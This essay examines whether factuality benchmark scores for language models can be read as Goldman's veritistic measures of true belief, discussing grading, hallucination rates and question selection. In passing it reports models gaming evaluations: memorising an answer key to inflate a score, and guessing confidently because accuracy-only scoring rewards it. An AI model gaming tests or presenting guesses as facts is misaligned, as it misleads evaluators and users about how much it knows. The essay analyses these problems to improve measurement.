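# Factuality benchmarks as measures of true belief: what scoring language models for truth assumes and omits

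## Veritistic value and factuality benchmarks

A factuality benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, used to measure how often a language model gets its facts right. Veritistic social epistemology, which Alvin Goldman set out at length in *Knowledge in a Social World* (1999), is a branch of philosophy that judges social practices by whether they lead people to true or false beliefs. Both put a number on success at getting the truth. But a benchmark score is not straightforwardly a score of Goldman's kind, because it measures a model's outputs rather than people's beliefs.

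*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short questions. The paper explains its grading using the question of which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. The answer is Wout Weghorst. A model might name him, wrongly name Virgil van Dijk, or reply that it doesn't know.

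Most people would rank the right name above an admission of ignorance, and the admission above a wrong name. OpenAI ranks these outcomes in the same order for its own models, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. But suppose one model gets 40 questions right and 60 wrong, while another gets 30 right, 10 wrong and declines the other 60. The ranking alone isn't enough to decide which did better, because that requires a numerical value for each outcome.

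### Knowledge, error and ignorance

For most of its history, epistemology, the study of knowledge, dealt with people reasoning on their own. Goldman objected that people get most of their beliefs from what others say and write. His book covers testimony, argumentation, the Internet, science, law and democracy, as listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* (2001). For each, he asks whether people's practices leave them with more or less of the truth.

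In *Social Epistemology*, an article that draws mostly on the book, Goldman (1999) defines a social practice as any series of events that involves at least two agents and helps to produce beliefs. He considers a practice intellectually good if, on average, it increases how much truth its users possess. He rejects agreement as a rival standard because a community gains little intellectually by agreeing that the earth is flat. Truth in his sense does not depend on what anyone believes, even when the categories involved are human inventions. People invented the days of the week, for example, but it is still true or false that a certain speaker gave his talk on a Tuesday. This matters for benchmarks because they contain many facts that rest on human categories. Two of the sample questions that Wei and colleagues print are about who received an engineering award in 2010 and which television station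 first showed a Canadian reality series.

Whether consulting a chatbot counts as a social practice under the definition above depends on whether the chatbot is an agent. The current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* records a related dispute over whether sentences that an AI produces are testimony, given that testimony seems to need a speaker who takes responsibility for it. Neither label matters much for measurement. Goldman (2000), in *Veritistic Social Epistemology*, lists communication technologies and their applications among the things the field should examine, alongside speakers, hearers, editors and publishers. A chatbot is a communication technology, so it can be tested in the same way as a newspaper, by what people believe after using it.

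*A Simulation Approach to Veritistic Social Epistemology* (Olsson 2011) summarises the relevant chapter of the book and distinguishes two kinds of value in Goldman's scheme. States of mind such as knowledge, error and ignorance have fundamental value or disvalue, while practices have only instrumental value, which comes from bringing those states about. Telling the truth is a good practice because hearers tend to end up with true beliefs, and lying is a bad one because they don't. Other practices are harder to judge. For example, asserting whatever one thinks more likely than not passes on true claims, but also false ones that happen to look probable.

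"Knowledge" here means just true belief. Goldman accepts a stronger sense, in which the belief must also come from a reliable process and must not be true by a certain kind of accident, but he makes little use of it in his social epistemology. So a fan who correctly guesses that Weghorst scored, and comes to believe it, knows it in this sense just as much as one who watched the match. Some philosophers object to this, and *Truth and weak knowledge in Goldman's veritistic social epistemology* questions whether mere true belief is a kind of knowledge.

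### Two measures of veritistic value

Goldman's main proposal uses degrees of belief, which are numbers from 0 to 1 that represent how strongly someone believes a proposition. In this graded measure, the veritistic value (V-value) of a person's state of mind on a question is their degree of belief in the true answer. In Olsson's example, Mary wonders whether it will rain tomorrow and believes to degree 0.8 that it will. If it rains, her V-value on the question is 0.8. If it stays dry, her V-value is 0.2, her degree of belief that it would not rain.

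The alternative, which Olsson calls trichotomous, suits people who think of belief as something one either has or lacks. It allows three attitudes to a proposition. If the proposition is true, believing it scores 1, withholding judgment scores 0.5, and rejecting it scores 0. In a later paper, *Social Epistemology: Theory and Applications*, Goldman (2009) describes this ranking as the standard view among epistemologists. He adds that a weak enough degree of belief in a truth might have negative value. Neither of the 1999 measures allows this, since the lowest score on both is 0.

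For yes-or-no questions, which Goldman mostly sticks to for simplicity, the two measures are consistent. Someone with no idea whether it will rain might believe that it will to degree 0.5, and the graded measure then gives 0.5, the same score the trichotomous measure gives for withholding judgment. The football question has many possible answers. A fan who spreads belief evenly over four players gives the true answer 0.25, but a trichotomous measure extended to cover this case would still award 0.5 for withholding judgment. (The comparison is this reference's own.) Most benchmark questions are "which" or "when" questions, so the choice of measure affects the score for ignorance, and therefore how much worse an error is than no answer.

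Both measures apply only to questions that interest someone. A belief about a matter nobody cares about has no V-value if true and no disvalue if false. Mary's 0.8 counts because she wants to know about the rain. Memorising the telephone directory therefore has no V-value if nobody is interested in its contents, but computing the V-value of a practice requires deciding whose questions to include.

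Suppose someone becomes interested in a question and tries to answer it by asking a friend or by looking. That practice gets positive credit if the person's V-value rises, negative credit if it falls, and none if it stays the same. In an example from Goldman's article, someone believes a true proposition to degree 0.40, then sees evidence that raises this to 0.80, which is a gain. If the proposition were false, the same change would be a loss. A source that only tells people what they already firmly believe therefore gets almost no credit, however accurate it is.

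Most practices reach more than one person, so Goldman averages across people. Olsson reproduces Goldman's example of a community of four people who all want to know whether a proposition is true, which it is. The table gives their degrees of belief in the proposition before and after they apply a practice, and the change for each person, calculated from those figures.

| Person | Before | After | Change |
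|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 0.40 | 0.70 | +0.30 |
| S2 | 0.70 | 0.90 | +0.20 |
| S3 | 0.90 | 0.60 | −0.30 |
| S4 | 0.20 | 0.80 | +0.60 |
| Mean | 0.55 | 0.75 | +0.20 |

The group's V-value rises from 0.55 to 0.75, so the practice has positive value in this application. The average hides large differences between individuals. S3 was nearly certain of the truth and became much less sure. S4 started out close to rejecting it and improved the most; the mean gain for the other three is under 0.07. Under Goldman's measure, one person's loss is cancelled out by an equal gain for another.

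One application is not enough to judge a practice, so a second average covers many applications, which should differ in the size of the group and in its members' initial beliefs. In passages that Olsson quotes from the book, Goldman says that a track record may be partly due to accident and that an untried practice has no record, so a practice should be judged by how it would perform across a range of possible uses rather than by its past record. He admits that this makes V-value very hard to determine. One cannot determine it by direct observation and has to reason from theory, usually with some background evidence.

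### The parts of a factuality benchmark

Researchers can run a factuality benchmark without examining anyone's beliefs, which is much of its appeal. The main ones are TriviaQA, Natural Questions, TruthfulQA, FreshQA, LongFact, SimpleQA, Chinese SimpleQA, *HalluLens* (2025), AbstentionBench, FactBench, FACTORY and AA-Omniscience. The older ones are still in use. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) relies on TruthfulQA, and *TIAR* (2026) tests its training method with AbstentionBench.

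Factuality benchmarks differ a lot in detail but share the same basic parts. Each has questions or, in some cases, prompts that call for a longer text. Human trainers wrote the questions in SimpleQA, with instructions to allow only one answer, so a question about where two people met has to specify "which city" or "which company". Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) of the testing firm Artificial Analysis report in *AA-Omniscience* that an automated agent drafted their benchmark's 6,000 questions from published sources. The firm has since revised the set, and its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* puts the current version at 3,000.

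A factuality benchmark also has an answer key, which gives the answer that counts as true for each question. In SimpleQA, an answer entered the key only if two people had reached it independently.

A grader, now usually another language model, then compares each reply with the key and labels it. SimpleQA has three labels: correct, incorrect and not attempted. Wei and colleagues are strict about hedging, so a reply that names Weghorst and adds that van Dijk may also have scored is incorrect, however unsure it sounds about van Dijk. AA-Omniscience has a fourth label, partially correct. If a question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, "24.8" is correct and "25" is partially correct.

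Whoever writes the grader's instructions decides where to draw the lines between labels. Another SimpleQA question asks for the day, month and year in which an album was certified Gold, and the key has October 23, 2018. If a model answers "2018", the reply looks like "not attempted" under Wei and colleagues' definitions, since it leaves out part of the answer but contradicts none of it. The SimpleQA grading prompt in *Cortex* (2026) counts incomplete answers as incorrect. The reply would probably be partially correct under the AA-Omniscience definitions. The same reply could therefore count as ignorance, error or something close to knowledge.

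A scoring rule turns labels into points. The simplest gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Others deduct points for wrong answers, though people disagree about how many. An aggregate then combines the points into a headline figure, usually an average that weights every question equally.

The aggregate under the simplest rule is accuracy, the share of all questions that the model answered correctly. Jackson and colleagues write it as c / (c + p + i + a), where c, p and i are the numbers of correct, partially correct and incorrect answers, and a is the number of abstentions. An abstention is a response that gives no answer because the model lacks the knowledge or enough confidence. Accuracy gives abstentions and wrong answers the same zero, so "I don't know" in response to a question about who scored counts the same as the wrong name.

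"Hallucination" is a looser word. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* defines hallucinations as plausible but false statements that language models generate. Kalai and colleagues add that the falsehood is confident. Wei and colleagues also include answers that no evidence supports, so by their definition a model could hallucinate something that turned out to be true. Here, a hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model presents as fact. On a short-answer benchmark, this is nearly the same as a wrong answer.

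The hallucination rate is easy to misread. Jackson and colleagues define it as i / (p + i + a), the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not correct. It is meant to show how often a model makes something up, rather than admitting it doesn't know, when it lacks the right answer. In their late 2025 tests, Grok 4 and GPT-5 (at its high reasoning setting) tied for the best accuracy, at 39%, but had hallucination rates of 64% and 81%. Grok 4 therefore gave wrong answers to about 39% of all questions and GPT-5 to about 49%, a difference that their accuracy scores do not reflect.

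The denominator leaves out the questions the model got right, though, so a low rate need not mean that its answers are mostly true. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26% and an accuracy of 16%. It therefore answered about 22% of all questions wrongly (26% of the 84% it did not get right), which is more than it answered correctly. Conversely, a model that got 99 questions out of 100 right and guessed wrongly on the last would have a hallucination rate of 100%. Artificial Analysis (2026) includes both measures in the latest version of its overall index of model ability, giving accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% and the avoidance of hallucination 5%.

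## The case for reading benchmark scores as veritistic scores

The makers of factuality benchmarks present them as tests of models, and Goldman's V-value belongs to people's beliefs. Treating a benchmark score as a veritistic score therefore takes an argument. It has four premises:

1. A factuality benchmark rates a model's outputs by their truth, on a chosen set of questions.
2. Benchmark scores influence which models companies build and which ones people use.
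3. Those models inform people.
4. To rate a source of information by how much truth it yields is to rate it veritistically.

If these hold, a benchmark score is a proxy for the V-value of consulting the model, whatever its makers intended.

The second premise, that scores have influence, explains why a bad proxy would do harm. Unlike the other premises, it has no bearing on whether a benchmark is a proxy for V-value, since a benchmark could be one even if everyone ignored it. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences, describes benchmarks as critical to the development of language models. It warns that a weak link between a test and what it is meant to measure can misdirect research and leave policy without good evidence. On factuality in particular, Kalai and colleagues argue that scoring models on accuracy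 encourages guessing.

On the third premise, *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies that found a surge in the use of language models for knowledge-related tasks, and an estimate that AI generates some or all of the text in about 9% of US news articles. People who read those articles get information from a model without using a chatbot. The argument also depends on whether readers and users believe what they are told, which is a separate question.

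### Matching the terms

Most parts of Goldman's scheme have a counterpart in a benchmark, though some are closer than others.

| Goldman's scheme | Benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Practice: a way of getting answers, such as asking a friend | Putting questions to one model under fixed settings | Users choose their own wording, tools and follow-up questions |
| Question of interest: one that somebody wants answered | An item in the question set | The benchmark's makers choose the items |
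| Belief state: a person's degree of belief in the true answer | The model's reply, as the grader labels it | A label on a text replaces a person's belief |
| Application: one use of the practice by a group | One question, put to the model once | There is no group and there are no prior beliefs |
| Average: over people, then over applications | Average over questions | The average over people disappears |

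Benchmark makers could narrow most of these gaps, for example by collecting questions from real users. The gap in the third row is more serious because the state of mind is what has value in Goldman's scheme, and a benchmark scores only one possible cause of that state.

This can make a large difference, as a simulation by Olsson illustrates. He and Staffan Angere built a program called Laputa, which generates random networks of people who investigate a yes-or-no question, tell each other what they think, and revise both their beliefs and their trust in one another. In one test, everyone was a truth teller, who asserts a claim when they believe it to a degree above 0.9, and in another, everyone was a liar, who asserts a claim when they believe it to a degree below 0.1. People began fairly reliable and fairly trusting. After 100 steps, truth telling had raised the average degree of belief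 in the truth by 0.292, out of a possible 0.5. Lying had raised it too, by 0.098, even though a benchmark that graded the liars' statements would give them a very low score. Olsson attributes the gain from lying to listeners gradually identifying the liars and treating their statements as evidence for the opposite. People also investigate for themselves, which presumably accounts for part of both gains.

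On the other hand, Goldman himself sometimes judges a practice by its outputs. In his 2009 paper, he discusses a ruling by Britain's highest court that made it easier for newspapers to defend stories in the public interest that they could not prove. He concludes that the change will arguably do veritistic good on balance, because fear of lawsuits had kept newspapers from printing stories that were presumably true. He cites no evidence about what readers believed before or after the ruling, but assumes that more true stories in print will mean more true beliefs. Someone who expects a model with more correct answers to leave its users better informed is making the same kind of inference, so the objection that premise 4 is too quick would also apply to Goldman's argument.

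A theorem gives one set of conditions under which the inference is safe. Goldman reports that he and Moshe Shaked proved that a person who revises beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, can expect to move closer to the truth. The person must know how likely the evidence is if the claim is true and if it is false. These two likelihoods must differ, and the person must not already be certain. With a chatbot, the person must know how often it asserts something when it is true and how often when it is false. Goldman admits that this is hard to know. A good benchmark would make it easier, so publishing a score could itself have veritistic value by showing people how far to trust the model.

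### Power and reliability

Goldman had an older set of standards for practices, which fit benchmarks more easily than V-value does. Thagard (1997), in *Internet Epistemology*, takes them from books that Goldman published in 1986 and 1992 and uses them to assess the early web. There are five:

- Reliability is the share of truths among all the beliefs that a practice produces.
- Power is its ability to help people find true answers to the questions that interest them.
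- Fecundity is its ability to produce many true beliefs for many people.
- Speed is how quickly it leads to true answers.
- Efficiency is how well it limits the cost of getting them.

Power corresponds to accuracy, since both count an unanswered question as a failure. Reliability corresponds to the share of attempted questions that the model answered correctly, which ignores abstentions. The difference matters to anyone choosing a source. Fallis (2008), in *Toward an Epistemology of Wikipedia*, asks whether someone buying an encyclopedia cares more about the amount of accurate information it contains or the proportion of its information that is accurate. He notes that philosophers have rarely studied everyday choices like this.

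The AA-Omniscience results that Jackson and colleagues reported in late 2025 show how far the measures can diverge. We calculated the reliability column below from their figures for accuracy and hallucination rate, leaving out partially correct answers.

| Model | Power (accuracy) | Reliability (correct among attempted) | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 39% | 50% | 64% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 44% | 81% |
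| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 42% | 26% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku combined the lowest hallucination rate of the three with the lowest reliability, so anyone who used the hallucination rate to find the source whose answers are most often true would have picked the wrong one. (None of the three would have been a good choice on these questions, since at best half their answers were right.)

Factuality scores don't measure fecundity, speed or efficiency, which were among Thagard's main reasons for judging the web favourably. By 1996 a physics archive of unpublished papers had more than 35,000 users in over 70 countries, and storing a page electronically cost less than a thousandth of a cent. He had the most doubts about the web's reliability. Clark, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue similarly in *Epistemic Alignment* that few older institutions, such as libraries and web search, can compete with language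 models on power and speed, but that users must weigh this against doubts about the models' reliability.

Fecundity matters most for the veritistic reading because a benchmark measures average accuracy per question, not the total number of true beliefs a model produces. Suppose a million people each ask one question of a model that is right 90% of the time, and ten million each ask one question of a model that is right 60% of the time. If everyone believes the answer, the first model produces 900,000 true beliefs and 100,000 false ones, and the second produces 6 million true and 4 million false. Which model did more good depends on what those people would have believed otherwise, which neither score measures.

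### Truth or capability

One could object to premise 1 that benchmark makers care about answers only as evidence of something else, such as how much a model knows. Social scientists call such a quantity a construct. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a model's capability as a construct because nobody can measure it directly, as one can measure height. Test questions are imperfect indicators of it, since a model that knows an answer might still fail a confusingly worded question.

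Construct validity is how well a test measures the construct it is supposed to measure. It originally had two parts. Convergent validity means that different tests of the same construct give similar results. Discriminant validity means that the test distinguishes its construct from others. If models that do well on SimpleQA also do well on AA-Omniscience, that is a sign of convergent validity. But if their SimpleQA scores track their arithmetic scores just as closely, SimpleQA may be measuring general ability rather than factual knowledge in particular.

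Premise 1 still holds, because the answers are true or false whatever a benchmark's makers hope to learn from them. But a benchmark that is valid as a test of capability may be a poor guide to V-value. A question about an obscure engineering award is an excellent test of how much a model knows if it separates the models that know a lot from those that don't, even though almost nobody wants to know the answer. On the veritistic reading, that lack of interest matters a great deal. Fallis (2006), in *Epistemic Value Theory and Social Epistemology*, would go further than Goldman and weight the value of each true belief by how interested people are in the topic.

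Conversely, a random sample of what people really ask chatbots might call on too many different abilities to measure a single construct, yet still be a good sample for estimating V-value. Testing the veritistic reading requires checking whether models with higher scores leave their users with more true beliefs. Agreement among benchmarks, however strong, can't establish that.

### Models without beliefs

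Another objection is that a model has no beliefs to be true or false. According to *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), language models lack any internal mechanism for forming, holding or revising beliefs, and their training fits their output to the way people use language without directly optimizing for correctness. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) is more open to attributing beliefs to models. It proposes accuracy as one condition for doing so, because true beliefs should help explain why a model performs so well, but it accepts that accuracy alone can't settle whether a model has beliefs.

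The veritistic argument doesn't depend on whether language models have beliefs. It concerns users' beliefs, and people can learn from things that believe nothing, such as railway timetables. Marchal and colleagues likewise argue that what matters for ethics and safety is how AI systems affect people and other systems, whether or not the AI systems can form justified beliefs.

*Epistemological Fault Lines* also objects that people who rely on these systems skip the process of testing and revising claims, even when the answers they get are accurate. On Goldman's measure, a veritist can count this against the model only if people who skip that process end up with more false beliefs later.

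### From test questions to other questions

A benchmark score is the frequency of correct answers on a fixed list of past questions, the kind of track record that Goldman thought insufficient for judging a practice. One advantage it has over the theoretical reasoning he expected to rely on is that a company can run a benchmark on a model before the public uses it. But the score is a poor guide to accuracy on other questions if it depends on features peculiar to the test. A model that memorised the answer key from its training text would score very well, but its users would gain almost nothing.

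Even without cheating, it is hard to generalize from questions with an answer key to the ones people ask, most of which have none. Goldman faced a general version of this objection, that a measure defined in terms of truth is useless if nobody knows which beliefs are true. He replied that it is good to be clear about what one is looking for, even when it is hard to find, just as an employer should specify the qualifications for a job. Olsson objects that specifying the qualifications is a waste of time if nobody could ever tell whether a candidate had them.

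Olsson answers that one can often rate a practice without knowing the truth in the case at hand. Suppose someone asks a meteorologist friend whether it will rain tomorrow. If the friend is as likely to be right when rain is coming as when it isn't, the value of asking doesn't depend on tomorrow's weather. Olsson calls such practices truth invariant. Asking a friend who always predicts rain works perfectly on wet days and is useless on dry days, so that practice is truth variant. Many medical tests are also truth variant, because they are better at detecting a disease than at ruling it out, or the reverse.

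If consulting a model were truth invariant, a benchmark could measure the model's reliability on questions with known answers, and that figure would carry over to similar questions without them. There are two reasons to doubt that it is truth invariant. First, Olsson thinks the practices epistemologists discuss are mostly truth invariant, and he connects this with their generality, since "asking a friend" refers to no particular friend. A benchmark rates one particular model, so consulting that model is more like asking the friend who always predicts rain. Second, if training fits a model's output to common usage, as *Epistemological Fault Lines* maintains, we would expect the model to do better when the truth is what people usually write than when it competes with a popular mistake.

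For truth-variant practices, Olsson proposes an average weighted by how likely each answer is to be true:

V(practice) = P(p) × V(practice, if p is true) + P(not-p) × V(practice, if p is false)

Here P(p) is the probability that the proposition p is true, and V is the veritistic value. The following example is this reference's own and uses the share of correct answers in place of V. Suppose a model is asked whether two medicines interact, and it is right 95% of the time when they do and 60% when they don't. On a benchmark where half the pairs interact, it scores 77.5%. If only one in ten of the pairs that users ask about interact, the same model will be right 63.5% of the time, because the mix of questions is different.

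So Olsson's argument applies to benchmarks only if their makers report results separately for each kind of question and someone knows how common each kind is in real use. A single overall score can't be reweighted to match that use. Prevalence figures often exist for diseases. Olsson cites an estimate that 0.3% of adults in Western and Central Europe have HIV, which would be enough to weight the results of a new test.

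### Wikipedia and search engines

Philosophers have already rated other sources of information by their tendency to produce true beliefs. Goldman (1987) proposed that standard for social procedures in general in *Foundations of social epistemics*, and Fallis applied it to Wikipedia, asking whether people are more likely to gain knowledge because Wikipedia exists. Much of his evidence, like benchmark data, comes from experts who graded texts. He cites a study by the journal *Nature* that found Wikipedia's science entries only slightly less reliable than those of *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, and a study of Wikipedia's medical entries that found significant omissions but no inaccuracies. Fallis concludes that Wikipedia's power, speed and fecundity arguably outweigh any deficit in reliability.

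Fallis also considers two things that benchmark scores leave out. The first is what people would use instead. He argues that Wikipedia is most fairly compared with the free websites that a search engine would otherwise turn up, rather than with *Britannica*. Benchmarks usually compare models with each other, which helps someone choose between them but doesn't show whether any of them is better than what that person would otherwise use. The second is how easily readers can spot errors. Wikipedia has warnings on disputed entries and a public record of every edit, and Fallis points out that even a fairly unreliable source can be useful to people who trust it to the right degree.

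The work on search engines is more explicitly veritistic. In *Re-assessing Google as Epistemic Tool in the Age of Personalisation*, the philosopher de Villiers-Botha evaluates Google Search in terms of veritistic value and notes that few such assessments exist. She reports that Goldman suggested rating search engines by precision, the share of returned documents that are relevant, and recall, the share of all relevant documents that the engine returns. These resemble reliability and power but measure relevance instead of truth, and a relevant page can be full of falsehoods. In 2012 Simpson added further criteria, including whether an engine ranks reliable sources above merely relevant ones. De Villiers-Botha worries that personalisation undermines this ranking, because an engine may favour what a user seems to want over what is reliable. The same worry applies to chatbots that adapt to their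 users. A benchmark normally tests a model without information about the person asking, so its score may not hold when the model has that information.

*Answering machines* (2022) argues that some epistemic standards apply to search engines whatever their users want, which supports scoring them on more than user satisfaction. It divides their work into two tasks, identifying what question someone is asking and then helping to answer it. SimpleQA includes only questions with one possible answer, which removes most of the first task. A high score is therefore evidence about the second task, and a model could get one while often misunderstanding the vaguer questions that people type.

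The closest precedent for language models is the work of Clark and colleagues. They borrow Goldman's distinction between error and ignorance and represent each user's preference between the two as a number, from 0 for someone who mainly wants to avoid false information to 1 for someone who mainly wants coverage. They also use the standards that Fallis applied to Wikipedia. But they ask whether people can tell a chatbot how they want information delivered, and they apply their framework to the policies and product features of OpenAI and Anthropic, not to benchmark scores. No published work appears to explicitly apply Goldman's veritism to language-model benchmarks. Reading benchmark scores as estimates of V-value is therefore an interpretation that the benchmarks' makers have not proposed.

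## Which questions are asked

SimpleQA awards one point for naming a man who won an engineering award and one point for giving the date a country album went Gold. Averaging over questions this way treats every true answer as equally valuable. Few philosophers who have written on the subject believe that, though they disagree about what makes one truth worth more than another. If they are right, true answers need to be weighted before their count can stand in for V-value, and choosing which questions to ask already sets some of those weights.

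### Trivial truths

Treanor (2012), in *Trivial Truths and the Aim of Inquiry*, sets out the usual argument that inquirers want significance as well as truth. Suppose there are two doors. Behind one is the distance in millimetres between two grains of sand, and behind the other is the fact that stars form when massive clouds of molecular hydrogen collapse under gravity. An inquirer would rather open the second door. If she wanted only truth, the argument goes, she wouldn't care which she opened.

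Goldman gives the 323rd number in the telephone directory of Wichita, Kansas, as one example of a truth not worth having. He concludes, in a passage quoted in *What Is Interesting?* (Grimm 2011), that possessing more truth can't be the only thing that counts in inquiry.

Goldman's requirement that a question interest somebody either admits a question or excludes it. In a section of *Knowledge in a Social World* headed "Complications", he considers whether questions of greater interest should also count for more. His example is a ship's crew, some of whom need particular facts more than others do. He grants that a good practice would get those facts to the people who need them, even if the crew's average knowledge stayed low. But he also writes that "sensitivity to relative amounts of interest should play a modest role" in judging a practice, as Fallis reports in *Epistemic Value Theory and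 Information Ethics* (2004), because he worries that epistemology would otherwise turn into a study of what is useful. In 2006, Fallis proposed weighting each true belief by people's interest in its topic, without limiting interest to a modest role.

Grimm objects that Goldman's criterion of interest admits almost any question. Anyone who wants to telephone the 323rd subscriber in Wichita is interested in the number. People are interested in where their dentist's office is and what is on sale at the supermarket, but Grimm thinks it would be bizarre to call these matters important from a purely intellectual point of view. He looks instead for topics that are interesting in their own right, and suggests that three questions lie behind most of them: what is there, how does it work, and how did it get to be that way? By that standard, the name of the singer of a half-remembered song doesn't qualify,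 however badly someone wants to know it, and neither would many of the items in SimpleQA.

The philosopher of science Philip Kitcher ties significance more closely to people. He thinks inquiry aims to answer "the questions that matter to us", some of them practical and others simply fascinating. Grimm (2008), in *Epistemic Goals and Epistemic Values*, finds this true but vague. Grimm also cites Jonathan Kvanvig and Michael Lynch, who hold that even the most trivial truth is worth believing, though other concerns usually outweigh its value. Grimm replies that nobody, even with unlimited time, would gain anything by counting the specks of dust on a desk.

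Goldman's broad standard for which questions count seems about right for judging a source of information. Someone who asks a chatbot for the dentist's address and gets a false one has been badly served, whether or not addresses matter in pure inquiry. Kitcher's version also has a practical advantage, since we can find out, at least roughly, which questions matter to people by looking at what they ask.

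Treanor thinks the argument about sand and stars is bad because it assumes that each sentence contains the same amount of truth. "Affan has a daughter and a son" contains more truth than "Affan has a daughter", so an inquirer who prefers to learn the longer sentence may just want more truth. The sentence about stars also contains several truths, including that stars form, that they form from clouds of hydrogen, and that those clouds have collapsed. A sentence's grammar doesn't show how many truths it contains. Bertrand Russell pointed out that "Socrates is dead" combines two statements, that Socrates was alive and that he isn't now. Treanor compares counting sentences to measuring whisky by counting swigs from a shared bottle. He claims only that this argument fails to refute the view that truth is the only goal of inquiry, not that he has proved the view. Treanor (2020), in *Perspectivalism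 About Knowledge and Error*, still describes the apparent differences in value among truths as a significant challenge to theories that judge beliefs by the amount of truth in them, but he traces the challenge to a mistaken picture of how knowledge adds up.

If anything, this reply supports weighting true answers differently, because a benchmark score counts them without measuring how much truth each contains. The question about the album requires a day, a month and a year, while others require only a surname, and each earns one point. The average needs weights for significance if truths differ in significance, or weights for size if they differ only in size, and no one has a unit for size.

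### Misconceptions, trivia and paid work

Benchmark makers have mostly chosen their questions for other reasons. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, were after one particular fault. A model that imitates human text well will tend to repeat popular mistakes, which Lin and colleagues call imitative falsehoods. They wrote 817 questions in 38 categories that some people would get wrong because of a misconception, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. (GPT-3, OpenAI's main model at the time, replied that you may develop arthritis.)

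TruthfulQA tested its first batch of questions on the largest version of GPT-3 and removed the ones the model consistently got right, which left 437. It then added 380 that people and models were expected to get wrong, without testing them on the model. The paper acknowledges that this procedure looks for a weakness "rather than testing models on a useful task".

The choice of questions can reverse how models rank. On TruthfulQA, larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones. Lin and colleagues also wrote control questions with the same syntax but no misconception behind them, and the larger models did better than the smaller ones on those.

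On the veritistic reading, misconceptions belong in a benchmark because Goldman gives a source credit for improving people's beliefs. Someone who is 90% sure that cracking their knuckles causes arthritis has a V-value of only 0.1 on that question, so a source that changes their mind can do a lot of good. But some misconceptions matter more than others. Lin and colleagues suspected that more people would believe false answers about health or law than false answers about proverbs or fairytales, so they also looked separately at the categories with a real risk of deception, where the models still did poorly. This is a crude weighting of 1 for the risky categories and 0 for the rest.

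Wei and colleagues wanted SimpleQA's questions to be hard for models and easy to grade. Each question had to have a single, indisputable answer that would not change over time, and it had to be answerable by the end of 2023. The trainers who wrote the questions also looked at answers from four OpenAI models, and if all four were correct, they had to write a different question. For most of the process the four were versions of GPT-4, but near the end Wei and colleagues replaced one with the weaker GPT-3.5 so that the benchmark would contain some easier questions and reveal more about small models.

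Wei and colleagues list no requirement that anyone would want to know the answer to a question. They also set no target proportions for topics. They had ChatGPT label the topics afterwards, which gave 858 questions on science and technology, 709 on politics and 550 on art. Politics makes up about 16% of a model's score because the trainers happened to write that many politics questions. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions, and Fandom, which hosts fan-written encyclopedias about television series, games and similar subjects, was a source for 410.

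Jackson and colleagues chose topics more carefully when they built AA-Omniscience. Its 42 topics fall into six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. They chose these domains because people working in them earned 44% of US wages in 2024, increasingly use language models, and do work that requires precise facts.

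Wages are a sensible proxy for practical importance, but they leave out many questions people have outside paid work, such as how to sort out a parent's pension or why the tide is out. The 44% also applies to domains rather than to individual questions. Jackson and colleagues wanted questions whose answers only an expert would know, which can lead to very obscure facts. The examples in their instructions to the grader include the Arkansas county that contained a 79-acre farm at issue in a 1963 court case, and the version of a programming library that first let users pass an empty list to a certain function. Law and software matter a great deal to the economy, but that doesn't mean these two facts do. The agent that wrote the questions did discard some trivia, such as when someone last modified a page of software documentation, because the answer depended on one particular source. The questions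 are all in English, and many of the sources come from the United States, Britain and other English-speaking countries.

### Questions from real conversations

An alternative is to use prompts that people have actually typed. *FactBench* (Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) took the English opening prompts from a public collection of a million chatbot conversations and narrowed them to 1,000 prompts on 150 topics. The table shows the selection steps.

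| Step | Prompts left |
|---|---|
| Collect distinct opening prompts | 294,333 |
| Remove prompts that don't fit a common topic | about 151,600 |
| Keep prompts whose answers a web search can check | about 70,000 |
| Keep prompts with high scores for usefulness | about 4,200 |
| Keep prompts that produced the most false or unconfirmed statements | 1,000 |

In their first cut, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues used a clustering program to group prompts by topic and dropped the 48.5% it couldn't place, because they considered these niche requests. For the third cut, two language models scored each prompt from 1 to 5 on whether it was clear, would apply to other users, might interest a broader audience, and was something a model could be expected to handle.

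The score for broad interest is the closest any of these four benchmarks comes to measuring significance, but it seems an odd measure. Typing a prompt is already good evidence of interest in the answer, and under Goldman's rule one interested person is enough. Nearly half of these people's requests were niche. A model that does well on popular topics and badly on everything else would often fail its users, but its FactBench score would barely reflect this.

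Fatahi Bayat and colleagues considered drawing a random sample from the 70,000 prompts that remained after the second cut, but decided against it because it might include unclear or overly specific requests. That makes sense for their purpose of finding prompts that cause models to make things up. But people do send such requests, so a random sample would have given a better estimate of how well a model informs its users than the 1,000 prompts they chose. It would still have had the limits of the original collection, whose strongest models included GPT-4 and Claude 2. People may well ask different things of today's much more capable models.

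### What filtering by difficulty does to a score

All four benchmarks favour questions that models get wrong, because a benchmark can't distinguish between models if they all answer nearly every question correctly, a condition researchers call saturation. TriviaQA and Natural Questions were saturated by 2024, according to Wei and colleagues. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), released in October, leaves out saturated questions from the original set. Most models scored lower on it, which the firm attributes to the change in questions. Even so, Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the new set correctly, about twice the best accuracy on the original set a year earlier.

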